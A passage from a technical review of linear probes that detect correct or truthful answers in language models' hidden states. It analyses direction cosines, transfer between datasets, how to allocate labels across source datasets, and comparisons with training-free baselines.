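Their own transfer results are hard to reconcile with this. They used the ARC direction to choose one of the four options for each biology question, and compared this method with choosing the option the model gave the highest probability.

| Model | Model's own probabilities | ARC direction | Biology direction |
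|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.7% | 42.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 40.3% | 60.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.0% | 60.7% | 48.7% |

For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the ARC and biology directions had an absolute cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction added 20 points on biology, while the biology direction added none. The biology direction was probably a poor estimate because it came from MMLU's validation set, which usually has 10 to 30 questions per subject. The low cosine is therefore weak evidence about whether biology and general science share a correctness direction.

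Fifty questions may also be too few, based on a rough calculation from the published figures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average ARC difference is 11.1 times as long as $\sigma$, the typical standard deviation of a single value in the differences, so its squared length is about $123\sigma^2$. Averaging 50 vectors of 4,096 values each leaves noise with a squared length of about $4096\sigma^2/50\approx82\sigma^2$. Only a third of the measured squared length is then signal, and two directions from separate sets of 50 ARC questions would have a cosine of about 0.34. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the same calculation gives 0.68.

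If the directions for the other datasets are as noisy as this, dividing the cosines by these figures corrects for the noise. The highest cosine for Llama 3.1 8B rises from 0.10 to about 0.30, and the highest for Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.31 to about 0.46. These are still far from 1, so the datasets seem to differ, but much less than the raw cosines suggest.

Armstrong and colleagues found better evidence of a separate direction in TruthfulQA. In the three smallest models, the ARC direction improved TruthfulQA accuracy by 5 to 13 points, while the direction computed on TruthfulQA itself improved it by 38 to 45 points. The ARC direction helped most in Gemma 2 2B, where the cosine between the two directions was also highest, at 0.30. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues, the ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points. This result is less informative because HellaSwag's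 own direction also did worse than the model's probabilities in two of the three models.

Anyone can measure the effect of noise without these approximations by splitting every dataset in half. The average cosine between a half of $A$ and a half of $B$, divided by the square root of the product of the two within-dataset cosines, estimates what the cosine would be without noise:

$$\cos_{\text{corrected}}(A,B)=\frac{\cos(A_1,B_1)}{\sqrt{\cos(A_1,A_2)\,\cos(B_1,B_2)}}.$$

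Averaging a raw cosine over several training runs, as Azizian and colleagues did, makes it less variable but doesn't remove its bias towards zero. Correcting for that bias makes little difference in Lee and colleagues' data. With a within-dataset cosine of 0.85 for every dataset, the correction would raise the average cosine between datasets from 0.12 to 0.14.

### Weighting the cosine by the data

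The plain cosine treats every direction in the hidden state as equally important, which is a deeper problem than noise. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that, in Llama 3.3 70B, hidden states with 8,192 values varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can disagree completely along the thousands of other directions and still rank every pair of answers the same way.

The paper therefore uses a cosine weighted by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data, known as the Mahalanobis cosine:

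$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The plain cosine can be much lower. For example, hidden states might have two uncorrelated values, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The probes $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are orthogonal, so their plain cosine is 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98 because both depend almost entirely on the first value. The plain cosine can also be too high. For the same hidden states, the probes $(0,1)$ and $(0.3,1)$ have a plain cosine of 0.96, but the correlation between their scores is only 0.32.

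The experiments covered five kinds of true and false statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics), two kinds of lying, and three existing tests of honesty. For each pair of datasets, the researchers compared a probe trained on one with a reference probe trained on the other. The weighted cosine predicted transfer with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. Most plain cosines were close to zero, even for pairs with excellent transfer. The probe trained on definitions, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

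Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the result to other models, layers and concepts and proved why it holds. Their proof assumes balanced classes whose scores follow normal distributions. Let $m$ be the distance between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, in within-class standard deviations, and let $M$ be the same distance for the reference probe. If the reference is the best linear probe for the target, then

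$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \cos_\Sigma=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+m^2/4}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1+M^2/4}}{M}.$$

Both expressions follow an S-shaped curve as $m$ increases, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. With $M=2$, for example, a probe with $m=1$ has a weighted cosine of 0.63 and an AUROC of 0.76. A straight line between the endpoints would give an AUROC of 0.77 at that cosine.

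These formulas also apply to the reversed HaluEval scores that Cho and colleagues reported. For Qwen2 7B, the TruthfulQA probe's score on HaluEval implies a weighted cosine of about −0.54, although the plain cosine was close to zero.

The weighting matters for the argument about why probes fail, because a plain cosine near zero no longer shows that two datasets have nothing in common. It doesn't help a builder choose sources for an unlabelled target, because the reference probe needs labels from that target, and with those labels the builder could measure the AUROC directly. If the weighted cosine predicts transfer, the pairs that failed to transfer in Azizian and colleagues' experiment must have low weighted cosines as well.

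### Removing directions to see what remains

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that there are shared directions, domain-specific directions, and directions that work in only some domains. A probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of them. Poor transfer then means that the probe relied on domain-specific directions. Such directions may still exist when a probe transfers well, because the probe may not have used them.

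To separate them, the researchers used a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, they trained a probe on all domains together, scaled its direction $v$ to unit length, and removed it from every hidden state:

$$h\;\leftarrow\;h-(h^\top v)\,v.$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until they had five general directions at right angles to each other. The first classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain, and the later ones also did well in every domain. They also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. In the second stage, they trained probes on one domain at a time, using the information that remained. Most of these probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others.

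So Llama 3.3 70B had directions of both kinds. But the number of directions removed isn't a count of separate truth features, because it depends on the removal method. When Lee and colleagues removed the difference of means instead of a probe's weight vector, detection dropped to an AUROC of 0.499 after a single removal. Removing that difference gives the two classes the same average, which leaves a linear probe essentially nothing to use. Removing a weight vector usually leaves the averages different along other directions, which the next probe can find.

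The domain-specific directions could still be artefacts of how each set of statements was written. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements, which the paper acknowledges may have introduced subtle biases. An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that artefacts aren't the whole explanation. The researchers shifted the model's activations along each direction while it processed factual questions. Most domain-specific directions made the model favour the correct answer over a wrong one more strongly, which would be unlikely if each reflected only the style of its dataset. The general direction had the opposite effect. All these effects were small and rarely changed an answer.

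Another experiment looked for directions that only some domains share. The researchers erased everything that let a linear probe recognise truth in one domain, then retrained probes on the others. The new probes were still nearly perfect in their own domains, but they transferred to some other domains and failed completely on others. The erased information was therefore needed for transfer between some pairs of domains but not others.

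They then fitted a model that divided the hidden states into parts, each used by a particular set of domains. The best fit gave the most weight to parts shared by three to six domains, and little to a part shared by all domains or to parts used by only one. The fitting method explains some of this, because it penalised the total size of all the parts, and a part shared by six domains can account for many transfer scores while being counted only once. The penalty favours broad sharing over narrow sharing, but it should favour a part shared by all domains most, so the greater weight on intermediate groups probably reflects something in the data.

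### Why a joint probe says little about new domains

The strongest evidence for a shared direction in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* is that the joint probe described earlier did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. But the joint probe was trained on data from every test domain, and the paper warns that training on diverse data never guarantees coverage.

A joint probe can work even if the domains have nothing in common. Suppose each domain has its own correctness feature, which varies within that domain and stays almost constant in the others. Adding these features together gives one direction that works in all of them. On biology questions, for example, only the biology feature varies much, so it determines the ranking, while the other features add almost the same amount to every score. The sum would meet the definition of a shared direction, because it separates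 correct from incorrect answers in many domains, but it would be useless on a new domain with its own feature.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. When Azizian and colleagues summed their seven probe directions, the sum did almost as well as the individual probes, which suggests that the features used for one dataset vary little on the others. If the directions were orthogonal, equally long and equally variable on every dataset, the sum would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt7\approx0.38$ with each of them, and a ceiling of 0.90 would fall to 0.69. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also raises the possibility that its universal directions are combinations of domain-specific ones.

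The two papers differ mainly over what to call the direction a joint probe finds, which is a smaller disagreement than their titles suggest. Someone building a probe needs to know how much of that direction comes from features common to all domains, because only those features can help on a new one. A direct way to measure this is to train on increasing numbers of domains and test on one left out, as Liu and colleagues did for their curve over 14 task groups.

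### Predicting the curve from the cosines

The averaging model from earlier gives a rough idea of what a set of cosines implies for a larger mixture. None of the studies derives this curve, and it is an illustration of what shared and specific directions would imply, not a fit to data. Scale each domain's direction to unit length and let $r$ be the squared length of its shared part, which is $1/(1+\rho)$ in the earlier notation. Because only the shared parts overlap, $r$ is also the cosine between any two domains, which is something one can measure. In terms of $r$, the earlier formula for the cosine between an average of $k$ sources and a new domain becomes

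$$\cos\theta_k=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r+(1-r)/k}}\;\longrightarrow\;\sqrt r\quad\text{as }k\to\infty.$$

For $r=0.25$, the cosine with the new domain is 0.25 with one source, 0.32 with two, 0.38 with four and 0.43 with eight. It can never exceed 0.50. The table converts these cosines to AUROC for round classes whose averages are two standard deviations apart, which gives an in-domain ceiling of 0.92. The last column shows the number of sources needed to reach 90% of the limiting cosine.

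| Cosine between domains ($r$) | 1 source | 2 | 4 | 8 | No limit | Sources for 90% of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 39 |

The last column comes from setting $\cos\theta_k=0.9\sqrt r$ and solving for $k$, which gives $k\approx4.3\,(1-r)/r$. When the domains share little, progress is slow and easy to mistake for a plateau. At $r=0.1$, going from four sources to eight adds only 0.02, although the limit is another 0.05 higher.

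Lee and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.12, and their difference-of-means probes had an average in-domain AUROC of 0.834. From these values, the model predicts that a probe trained on one dataset would reach an AUROC of only about 0.55 on a new dataset of the same sort, rising to about 0.63 with an unlimited number of training datasets.

Such predictions will usually be too low, because noise makes the measured cosine smaller than the true one and a plain cosine also counts disagreement along directions that barely vary in the data. Each source's estimation error is unrelated to the others', so it averages out as sources are added, just as the dataset-specific parts do. Some of the apparent benefit of variety therefore comes from having more data. Using the corrected cosine for $r$ fixes the predicted limit, but when each direction is noisy, approaching that limit will take more sources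 than the formula gives.

The averaging step is fairly realistic, since Azizian and colleagues found that joint training worked about as well as summing separate probes. The assumption of round classes is less realistic, since their summed probes lost far less than round, orthogonal classes would imply. HaluEval's reversed scores also require directions that partly oppose each other, which the model does not allow.

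### When domains form clusters

Some pairs of domains are more similar than others, and assuming otherwise is the mistake most likely to mislead someone building a probe. Azizian and colleagues' factual recall datasets had similar directions and transferred well to each other, while biology and mathematics differed from them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a similar pattern, with directions shared by three to six domains.

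A small change to the model allows for clusters. Suppose two datasets have a cosine of 0.7 if they are in the same cluster, like TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and 0.2 if they are in different clusters. With the same two-standard-deviation gap between the classes, the scores on a new dataset are as follows.

| Source datasets | Cosine with the target | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One from another cluster | 0.20 | 0.61 |
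| Any number from that same cluster | at most 0.24 | at most 0.63 |
| Any number, each from a different other cluster | at most 0.45 | at most 0.74 |
| One from the target's own cluster | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| That one plus four, each from a different other cluster | 0.50 | 0.76 |

If the target is biology and all the sources are trivia datasets, the second row applies. The probe soon plateaus at 0.63, but only because the sources resemble each other. Adding a dataset from a new cluster would raise the score again.

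The last two rows show how a larger mixture can do worse than a smaller one. Adding four unrelated sources lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.76 because the one useful source then gets only a fifth of the weight in a plain average. This is the dilution suggested earlier for Azizian and colleagues' factual recall datasets.

If datasets form clusters, the curve for a single target rises slowly while the sources come from other clusters, jumps when a dataset from the target's own cluster joins the mixture, and may decline afterwards. The jumps come at different points for different orders and targets, so averaging over them to get $A(k)$ produces a gentle rise like that of the simple model. The average curve can therefore be smooth even if a few sources account for nearly all the transfer to each target.

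## Choosing which datasets to add and how many examples to take from each

Grading answers costs money, so most people building a probe have a fixed number of labels. They can use these labels for more examples from each dataset or for examples from more datasets. If a few datasets account for nearly all the transfer to a target, which datasets they choose should matter more than how many they use or how many examples they take from each. The available evidence mostly supports this.

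### Examples per dataset

Four studies varied the number of training examples and came to very different figures.

| Study | Training examples compared | What the probe reads | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10 or 800 from each of up to 41 datasets | Supplied answers | Unseen tasks | Similar accuracy |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Up to 48,540 from TriviaQA | The question alone | TriviaQA and five other datasets | 160 work well, 2,560 match the full set |
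| Armstrong and colleagues | 50 or 100 questions from ARC-Challenge | Supplied answers | ARC-Challenge | No gain from doubling |
| Cho and colleagues | 5 upwards from TruthfulQA | Supplied answers | TruthfulQA | 25 reach 90% of the full AUROC on GPT-2 |

Ten examples from each of 41 datasets make 410 training labels, compared with up to 32,800 for the full training set. But Liu and colleagues also used 100 validation examples per dataset to pick attention heads. They varied only the training split in this experiment, so the small run probably used about 4,500 labels in total.

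The TriviaQA figures are averages over ten runs at each training size. Larger models needed fewer examples. The simple sums needed the most, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues attribute this to the variety of arithmetic errors, which takes more examples to average out. These figures leave out the 10,000 questions used to choose the layer.

In the ARC experiment, accuracy stayed at 60.6% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B when the number of questions doubled, and fell from 67.8% to 65.6% for Gemma 2 2B. Each question came with one right answer and about three wrong ones, so 50 questions give roughly 200 labelled answers. Armstrong and colleagues treat only differences above about 8 points as statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a gain of 3 or 4 points.

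The 90% figure for GPT-2 overstates what 25 labels achieve, because it includes the 0.5 AUROC that guessing would score. The AUROC was 0.60 with 5 labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100, compared with about 0.77 with the full data. So 25 labels give about 70% of the full-data improvement over guessing, and 100 give nearly all of it.

### Why the figures differ

The choice between the two common linear probes makes little difference. On Qwen2 7B, Cho and colleagues compared logistic regression with a rule that assigns each answer to the nearer of the two class averages. The two scored within half a point of each other with up to 100 labels, and the class-average rule scored 1.2 to 1.5 points higher with 200 or more. Armstrong and colleagues found that logistic regression on the same 50 questions came within about 2 points of their averaged direction.

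Pairing matters more. When a dataset supplies a right and a wrong answer to the same question, subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels whatever the question contributed to both. Suppose each value in the hidden state has variance $\sigma_q^2$ between questions and $\sigma_a^2$ between answers to the same question. With $n$ labels, half of them correct, the sampling variance of each value in the difference of means is

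$$\frac{4\,(\sigma_q^2+\sigma_a^2)}{n}\ \text{ without pairs},\qquad \frac{4\,\sigma_a^2}{n}\ \text{ with pairs}.$$

If three quarters of the variance comes from the questions, training without pairs takes four times as many labels for the same precision. The model's own answers are normally unpaired because there is only one per question. A probe that reads only the question can't use pairs, because the right and wrong answers would share one hidden state. The lack of pairs is probably a large part of why the TriviaQA probes kept improving into the thousands of labels. For a probe that reads finished answers, a builder can get pairs by sampling several answers per question and keeping the questions with both right and wrong ones, though this over-represents questions the model answers inconsistently.

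The two smallest figures also come from tests on the training dataset itself. They show how few labels it takes to find a direction that works on TruthfulQA or ARC, but finding one that transfers is much harder. GPT-2's TruthfulQA probe, for example, transferred no better than chance.

None of the four studies measured how many labels it takes to train a probe that reads the model's own finished answers and is then used on a new dataset, which is what most builders need to know. The TriviaQA experiment comes closest, because its labels record whether the model itself succeeded. So I would plan for a few thousand labels in total rather than a few dozen.

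But more labels would not fix a mismatch between the answers used for training and the answers being judged. Armstrong and colleagues used their ARC direction to choose among five answers that the model had written to each TriviaQA question. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice. They attribute the result to format, since the ARC answers were short and the model's own were often full sentences, but they did not test a direction trained on answers in the matching format.

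### Labels that add little

Labels are less useful when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If a share $p$ of $n$ answers is correct and both classes have the same spread, the $n$ labels estimate the difference between the class means as precisely as $4p(1-p)\,n$ labels split evenly between right and wrong. Yang and colleagues found that three recent models got 93% to 96% of GSM8K right and 2% to 4% of SimpleQA. At 95% correct, 500 labels are as useful as 95 evenly split ones, and at 3% they are as useful as 58. A builder should check the model's success rate on a small sample before grading the rest.

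When the probe reads only the question, money is also better spent on new questions than on grading many answers to the same one. Yang and colleagues estimated the model's success rate on each training question from 100 sampled answers, then repeated the training with 10. With 10 answers, the probes for all three models were about as good on GSM8K, while on TriviaQA one got very slightly worse and two improved. The extra answers reduce the noise in a question's label but add no new questions to the training set.

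### Splitting a fixed budget

In the averaging model, spreading a fixed number of labels over more datasets makes each dataset's direction noisier but doesn't make the final direction noisier. With $B$ labels split evenly over $k$ datasets, the squared length of each dataset's estimation error is proportional to $k/B$. Averaging $k$ independent errors divides this by $k$, so the error in the final direction depends only on $B$.

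This gives a formula for comparing ways to spend the budget. Let $\bar c$ be the average cosine between the sources' directions and the target's, and $\bar r$ the average cosine between pairs of sources. Suppose the hidden states vary equally along $D$ directions and the class averages are two standard deviations apart. Then

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\bar c}{\sqrt{\dfrac1k+\left(1-\dfrac1k\right)\bar r+\dfrac DB}}.$$

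A good mixture has sources that resemble the target (high $\bar c$) but not each other (low $\bar r$). The number of labels, $B$, matters only through $D/B$, which is already only 0.05 with 2,000 labels and $D=100$. This value of $D$ is a rough choice and may be too pessimistic. With 41 sources and all cosines at 0.25, the formula predicts that cutting 800 examples per dataset to 10 would lower the AUROC by about 0.06, but Liu and colleagues saw little change in accuracy.

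### Trivia plus arithmetic

The probes that Yang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA, GSM8K or both show what variety can add. Their Brier score is

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\hat\mu_i)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the predicted chance of success on question $i$ and $\hat\mu_i$ is the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. Lower is better. Predicting 0.7 for a question that the model solves 90% of the time adds 0.04 to the sum. The table shows the scores on the five datasets that neither source came from.

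| Model | Trained on | SimpleQA | MATH | AIME | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | TriviaQA | 0.040 | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.123 |
| | GSM8K | 0.604 | 0.050 | 0.162 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| | Both | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.114 |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.059 | 0.127 | 0.108 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| | GSM8K | 0.518 | 0.068 | 0.157 | 0.112 | 0.160 |
| | Both | 0.061 | 0.138 | 0.095 | 0.142 | 0.168 |
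| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.107 | 0.151 |
| | GSM8K | 0.863 | 0.040 | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.227 |
| | Both | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.082 | 0.126 |

The mixture often came second on related datasets, but with only three probes, that means it beat just one other. On MATH it came last for two of the three models. AIME is the only dataset where it came first for all three. On MMLU and GPQA, it came first on both for GPT-OSS-20B, on neither for Qwen3 8B, and on one of the two for Olmo. Over all 15 comparisons, the mixture came first eight times and last five times.

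Averaged over the table, the mixture scores 0.100, TriviaQA alone 0.110 and GSM8K alone 0.233. Picking the better single source in each case would score 0.096, slightly better than the mixture. Like Ha and Vo's pairs, then, the mixture mainly protects against a bad source. It may also have contained twice as many questions as either source, so its small lead over TriviaQA could come from the extra questions rather than from variety.

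The worst scores in the table mostly reflect differences in success rate between datasets. GPT-OSS-20B gets 96% of GSM8K right and 4% of SimpleQA. Predicting 96% for every SimpleQA question would give a Brier score of at least 0.84, and the probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.863. As with a shifted threshold, a few labelled SimpleQA questions would correct most of this error. The table therefore can't show how much the second dataset improved the ranking of questions.

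### Difficulty and layer

Two datasets on the same subject can need different probe directions if one is harder. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows this with statements about how many of the listed cities are in a given country. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. A list of two doesn't require real counting, because the model can check each city separately. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two-step sums likewise scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

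A builder whose probe will face hard questions should therefore train on some, even if easier ones are cheaper to label. A hard source can also require fewer examples. Yang and colleagues trained one probe on 918 AIME questions and another on 7,473 GSM8K questions. On MATH, the AIME probe had a better Brier score for Olmo (0.044 against 0.050) and GPT-OSS-20B (0.032 against 0.040), but a much worse one for Qwen3 8B (0.122 against 0.068). Harder sources stop helping when the hidden states carry little signal about them. With one of the prompts in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on three-step sums scored only 0.59 on new three-step sums.

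The best layer to probe also differs between tasks. In the same study, probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from the early or middle layers, while probes for arithmetic and for real counting needed much later ones. A probe trained on a varied mixture at a single layer may therefore work poorly on some of the datasets in it. The difference can be large. With Llama 3.3 70B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read their TriviaQA probe at layer 76, where it scored 0.835 on simple sums, compared with 0.979 at layer 32. Here the earlier layer was better for arithmetic, so no general rule about depth can replace testing.

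Without target labels, a builder can hold out each source in turn, as when choosing the penalty $\lambda$, and pick the layer with the best average score on the source left out. The builder can also join hidden states from two or three layers into one vector, much as Liu and colleagues joined attention heads. If there are too few labels for either, a layer about two thirds of the way through the model is a reasonable default, since the best layers in Armstrong and colleagues' five models lay between 56% and 70% of the depth.

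### Spending 2,000 labels on a probe for medical questions

Suppose a builder can grade 2,000 answers and wants a probe for medical questions, but has no labelled medical questions of the kind users will ask. The builder can compare the options using the formula above. The table assumes, as in the earlier cluster example, that two datasets have a cosine of 0.7 if they are in the same cluster and 0.2 if they are not. It also assumes $D=100$, balanced classes and an in-domain ceiling of 0.92. Biomedical research questions, such as those in BioASQ, are assumed to be in the same cluster as the target.

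| Sources | AUROC with 2,000 labels | AUROC with 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| One trivia dataset | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Four trivia datasets | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Four datasets from different clusters, none biomedical | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Four datasets from different clusters, one biomedical | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| One biomedical dataset | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Four biomedical datasets | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Adding three more trivia datasets to the first barely improves the score. Training on four varied sources works better, but most of the advantage comes from the biomedical one. Using five times as many labels raises the score by 0.01 to 0.04, far less than choosing better sources does.

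The biomedical dataset does better alone than in the varied mixture because an even split dilutes it, as in the earlier example. An uneven split avoids this. With 1,400 labels from the biomedical dataset and 200 from each of the other three, the mixture scores 0.83, the same as the biomedical dataset alone. The uneven mixture also does slightly better if the biomedical dataset turns out to be a poor match for the target. If their cosine were only 0.3, perhaps because research questions differ from patients' questions, the biomedical dataset would score 0.66 alone and the uneven mixture 0.68. Adding other datasets therefore does little harm when the closest one keeps most of the labels, though in this example it doesn't help much either.

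Labels from the target itself help far more than added sources. By the same formula, a probe trained on 200 target questions would score 0.88, better than any row of the table. A builder who can get even a few hundred real medical questions graded should do that before adding sources. But a small target sample doesn't always produce a useful probe. Yang and colleagues trained one for Qwen3 8B on 348 GPQA questions, and its predictions had no correlation (−0.01) with the model's success on new ones.

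### An order for choosing sources

The first source should match the target in task format, difficulty and the way the model produces its answers, as well as in subject. A direction that Armstrong and colleagues derived from ARC's science questions raised accuracy on MMLU's world history questions by 14 points for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 22 for Gemma 2 2B. It added only 5 and 8 points on chemistry, which is much closer to ARC in subject. Both targets are four-option exams, so the format they share with ARC may have mattered more than the subject.

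After that, the builder can run a small pilot and add sources one at a time:

1. Grade about 100 answers from each candidate dataset, store the hidden states, and estimate each candidate's in-domain ceiling by cross-validation.
2. Set aside one or two datasets that resemble the target, and use them only to measure progress.
3. Train a probe on the first source and test it on every remaining candidate.
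4. Add the candidate on which the probe falls furthest below the ceiling, retrain, and test again.
5. Stop when the last three additions together have raised the average AUROC on the datasets set aside by less than 0.01.

Step 4 favours sources whose probes transfer poorly to one another, which keeps $\bar r$ low. With eight candidates, the pilot uses 800 of the 2,000 labels, most of which later become training data. An AUROC of 0.70 on 100 balanced answers has a standard error of about 0.05, so the pilot can distinguish a clear failure to transfer from a success but can't rank two similar candidates. The datasets set aside in step 2 need several hundred labels each, because 100 answers are too few to detect a gain of 0.01.

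Poor transfer to a new dataset is a reason to add it only if the dataset contains a real correctness signal. HaluEval would easily rank first in step 4, even though a probe trained on it probably detects how the wrong answers were written. Before adding a dataset like this, the builder should train a classifier on visible features such as length and format, or a probe on a very small model that can answer few of the questions. If either scores close to the ceiling, a probe trained on the dataset would mostly learn wording, and the builder should drop the dataset.

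The builder should also drop candidates with a ceiling near 0.5 and any addition that lowers the score on the held-out datasets. Once the sources are fixed, the remaining labels should go mainly to the source closest to the target. Training a final probe on the whole pilot pool needs no new labels, and it shows whether gains too small to count under the stopping rule would have added up.

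## Checking that a gain or a plateau is real

Held-out AUROC can rise as a builder adds datasets without the probe getting better at spotting mistakes. It can also flatten while the hidden states still hold signal that the probe doesn't use. Four checks detect the usual causes, mostly using hidden states the builder has already stored.

### Compare the probe with a score that needs no training

The logit comparison that Orgad and colleagues applied to single-source probes matters just as much for mixtures. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes, nearly always on 1,800 examples, while making the training data less and less similar to the test data. They measured performance with the prediction-rejection ratio, which tracks the quality of the remaining answers as one discards those the probe rates least likely to be correct.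 Random discarding scores 0 and perfect discarding scores 1. The untrained baseline is the probability the model gave to its whole answer.

The table shows averages over three short-answer datasets: SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA (questions asked in conversation). The probe is a small neural network that reads hidden states averaged over the answer.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, middle layer | Llama 3.1 8B, final layer | Gemma 2 9B, middle layer |
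|---|---|---|---|
| The target dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| A mixture without the target | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.30 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| None (answer probability) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

With Llama's middle layer, training the probe on a mixture instead of one same-task dataset raised its score from 0.26 to 0.46, closing more than half of the gap to the in-domain probe. The number of examples stayed the same, so the gain came from the choice and variety of sources. But the probe still scored below the answer's probability, which reached 0.57 without any labels, so a paper that reported only the probe scores would make the gain look like a clearer success than it was. For Gemma, the answer's probability beat even the probe trained on the target.

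A curve can also flatten because the score has fallen to the baseline. Stacey and colleagues built a hybrid that relies more on the answer's probability the further an answer lies from the training data. With Llama, it scored 0.61 when trained on the mixture and 0.57 in each of the three harder settings. The baseline also scores 0.57, so the probe was adding nothing in those settings, and the identical scores are not evidence of robustness.

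An ordinary probe could reach the same level more gradually. As training datasets are added, what the probe learns from the quirks of each one averages out, which may leave mostly the model's confidence in its output, and the logits already provide that. To test for this, one can group held-out answers with similar baseline scores and compute the probe's AUROC within each group. If it is close to 0.5, the probe has learned little beyond the baseline, and more datasets of the same kind are unlikely to help.

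In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026), the untrained score and the probe use the same feature, which makes the comparison especially clean. The feature measures how widely each attention head spreads its attention. If a head gives token $i$ a weight of $p_i$, its spread is

$$1-\sum_i p_i^2,$$

which is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 0.75 when it is split evenly over four. The untrained score averages this over all heads and treats a wide spread as a sign of error. Its average AUROC was 0.736 over five models and five datasets. A logistic regression on the separate heads reached 0.867 in-domain, but after transfer to another dataset it beat the plain average by only 0.001. All the benefit of training had disappeared.

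Hidden-state probes lost 0.299 when Ostmeier and colleagues tested them out of domain. According to the abstract, the untrained average matches a transferred hidden-state probe, but those probes score only 0.62 in the appendix. The average instead matches the probe trained on attention spread. The loss of 0.299 may overstate the problem for a well-chosen probe, because the hidden-state probes read the final layer, which transferred much worse than the middle layer in Stacey and colleagues' experiments.

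No single baseline works for every model. Average attention spread scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on three Qwen3 models but 0.536 on Llama 3.1 8B, where the entropy of the next-token probabilities scored 0.723. A probe for Llama could therefore easily beat the attention baseline and still do worse than entropy, which is simple to compute from the logits. It is safer to compute several baselines and choose among them on the source datasets.

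*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with six datasets and four models. Three standard detectors, each trained on one dataset, averaged between 0.52 and 0.58 AUROC on the other five. Five of the six training-free scores averaged between about 0.60 and 0.70, although several of those need extra answers from the model. Deng and colleagues did better with a trained probe by continuing each conversation to 20 turns, scoring every turn, and measuring the sharpest spike in the scores. This averaged 0.75 to 0.79 but required 19 more responses per question.

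Some transferred probes pass this check. In *Knowing When to Quit*, probes transferred between GSM8K and OlympiadBench beat whichever baseline was strongest at each rate of abandoning problems. However, both datasets consist of math problems.

A probe can beat a weak baseline and still be nearly useless. In Stacey and colleagues' tests of Llama on long answers, the baseline, which was the answer's probability, scored −0.01. The middle-layer probe trained on the mixture scored 0.03, compared with 0.32 in-domain.

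### Look for cues that identify the dataset

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) examines detectors for claims that a source text doesn't support. Its main dataset, RAGTruth, combines question answering, news summaries and a data-to-text task, where the model describes a business from a structured record. For Llama 2 7B, the leading detector had an AUROC of 0.732 on the three tasks together, but only 0.636, 0.577 and 0.395 within the individual tasks.

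The pooled score was higher than any of its parts because the tasks differ in how often the model fails. About 82% of the data-to-text responses in the test set contained an unsupported claim, compared with about 35% in the other two tasks. (These rates follow from the precision of classifiers that flagged every response.) Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. It catches 54% of the bad responses and wrongly flags 12% of the good ones, which gives an AUROC of

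$$0.5+\frac{0.54-0.12}{2}=0.71.$$

This is nearly as good as the leading detector, even though the rule doesn't use the answer. A hidden-state probe can easily learn the rule, since a logistic regression on the last layer identified the data-to-text prompts perfectly.

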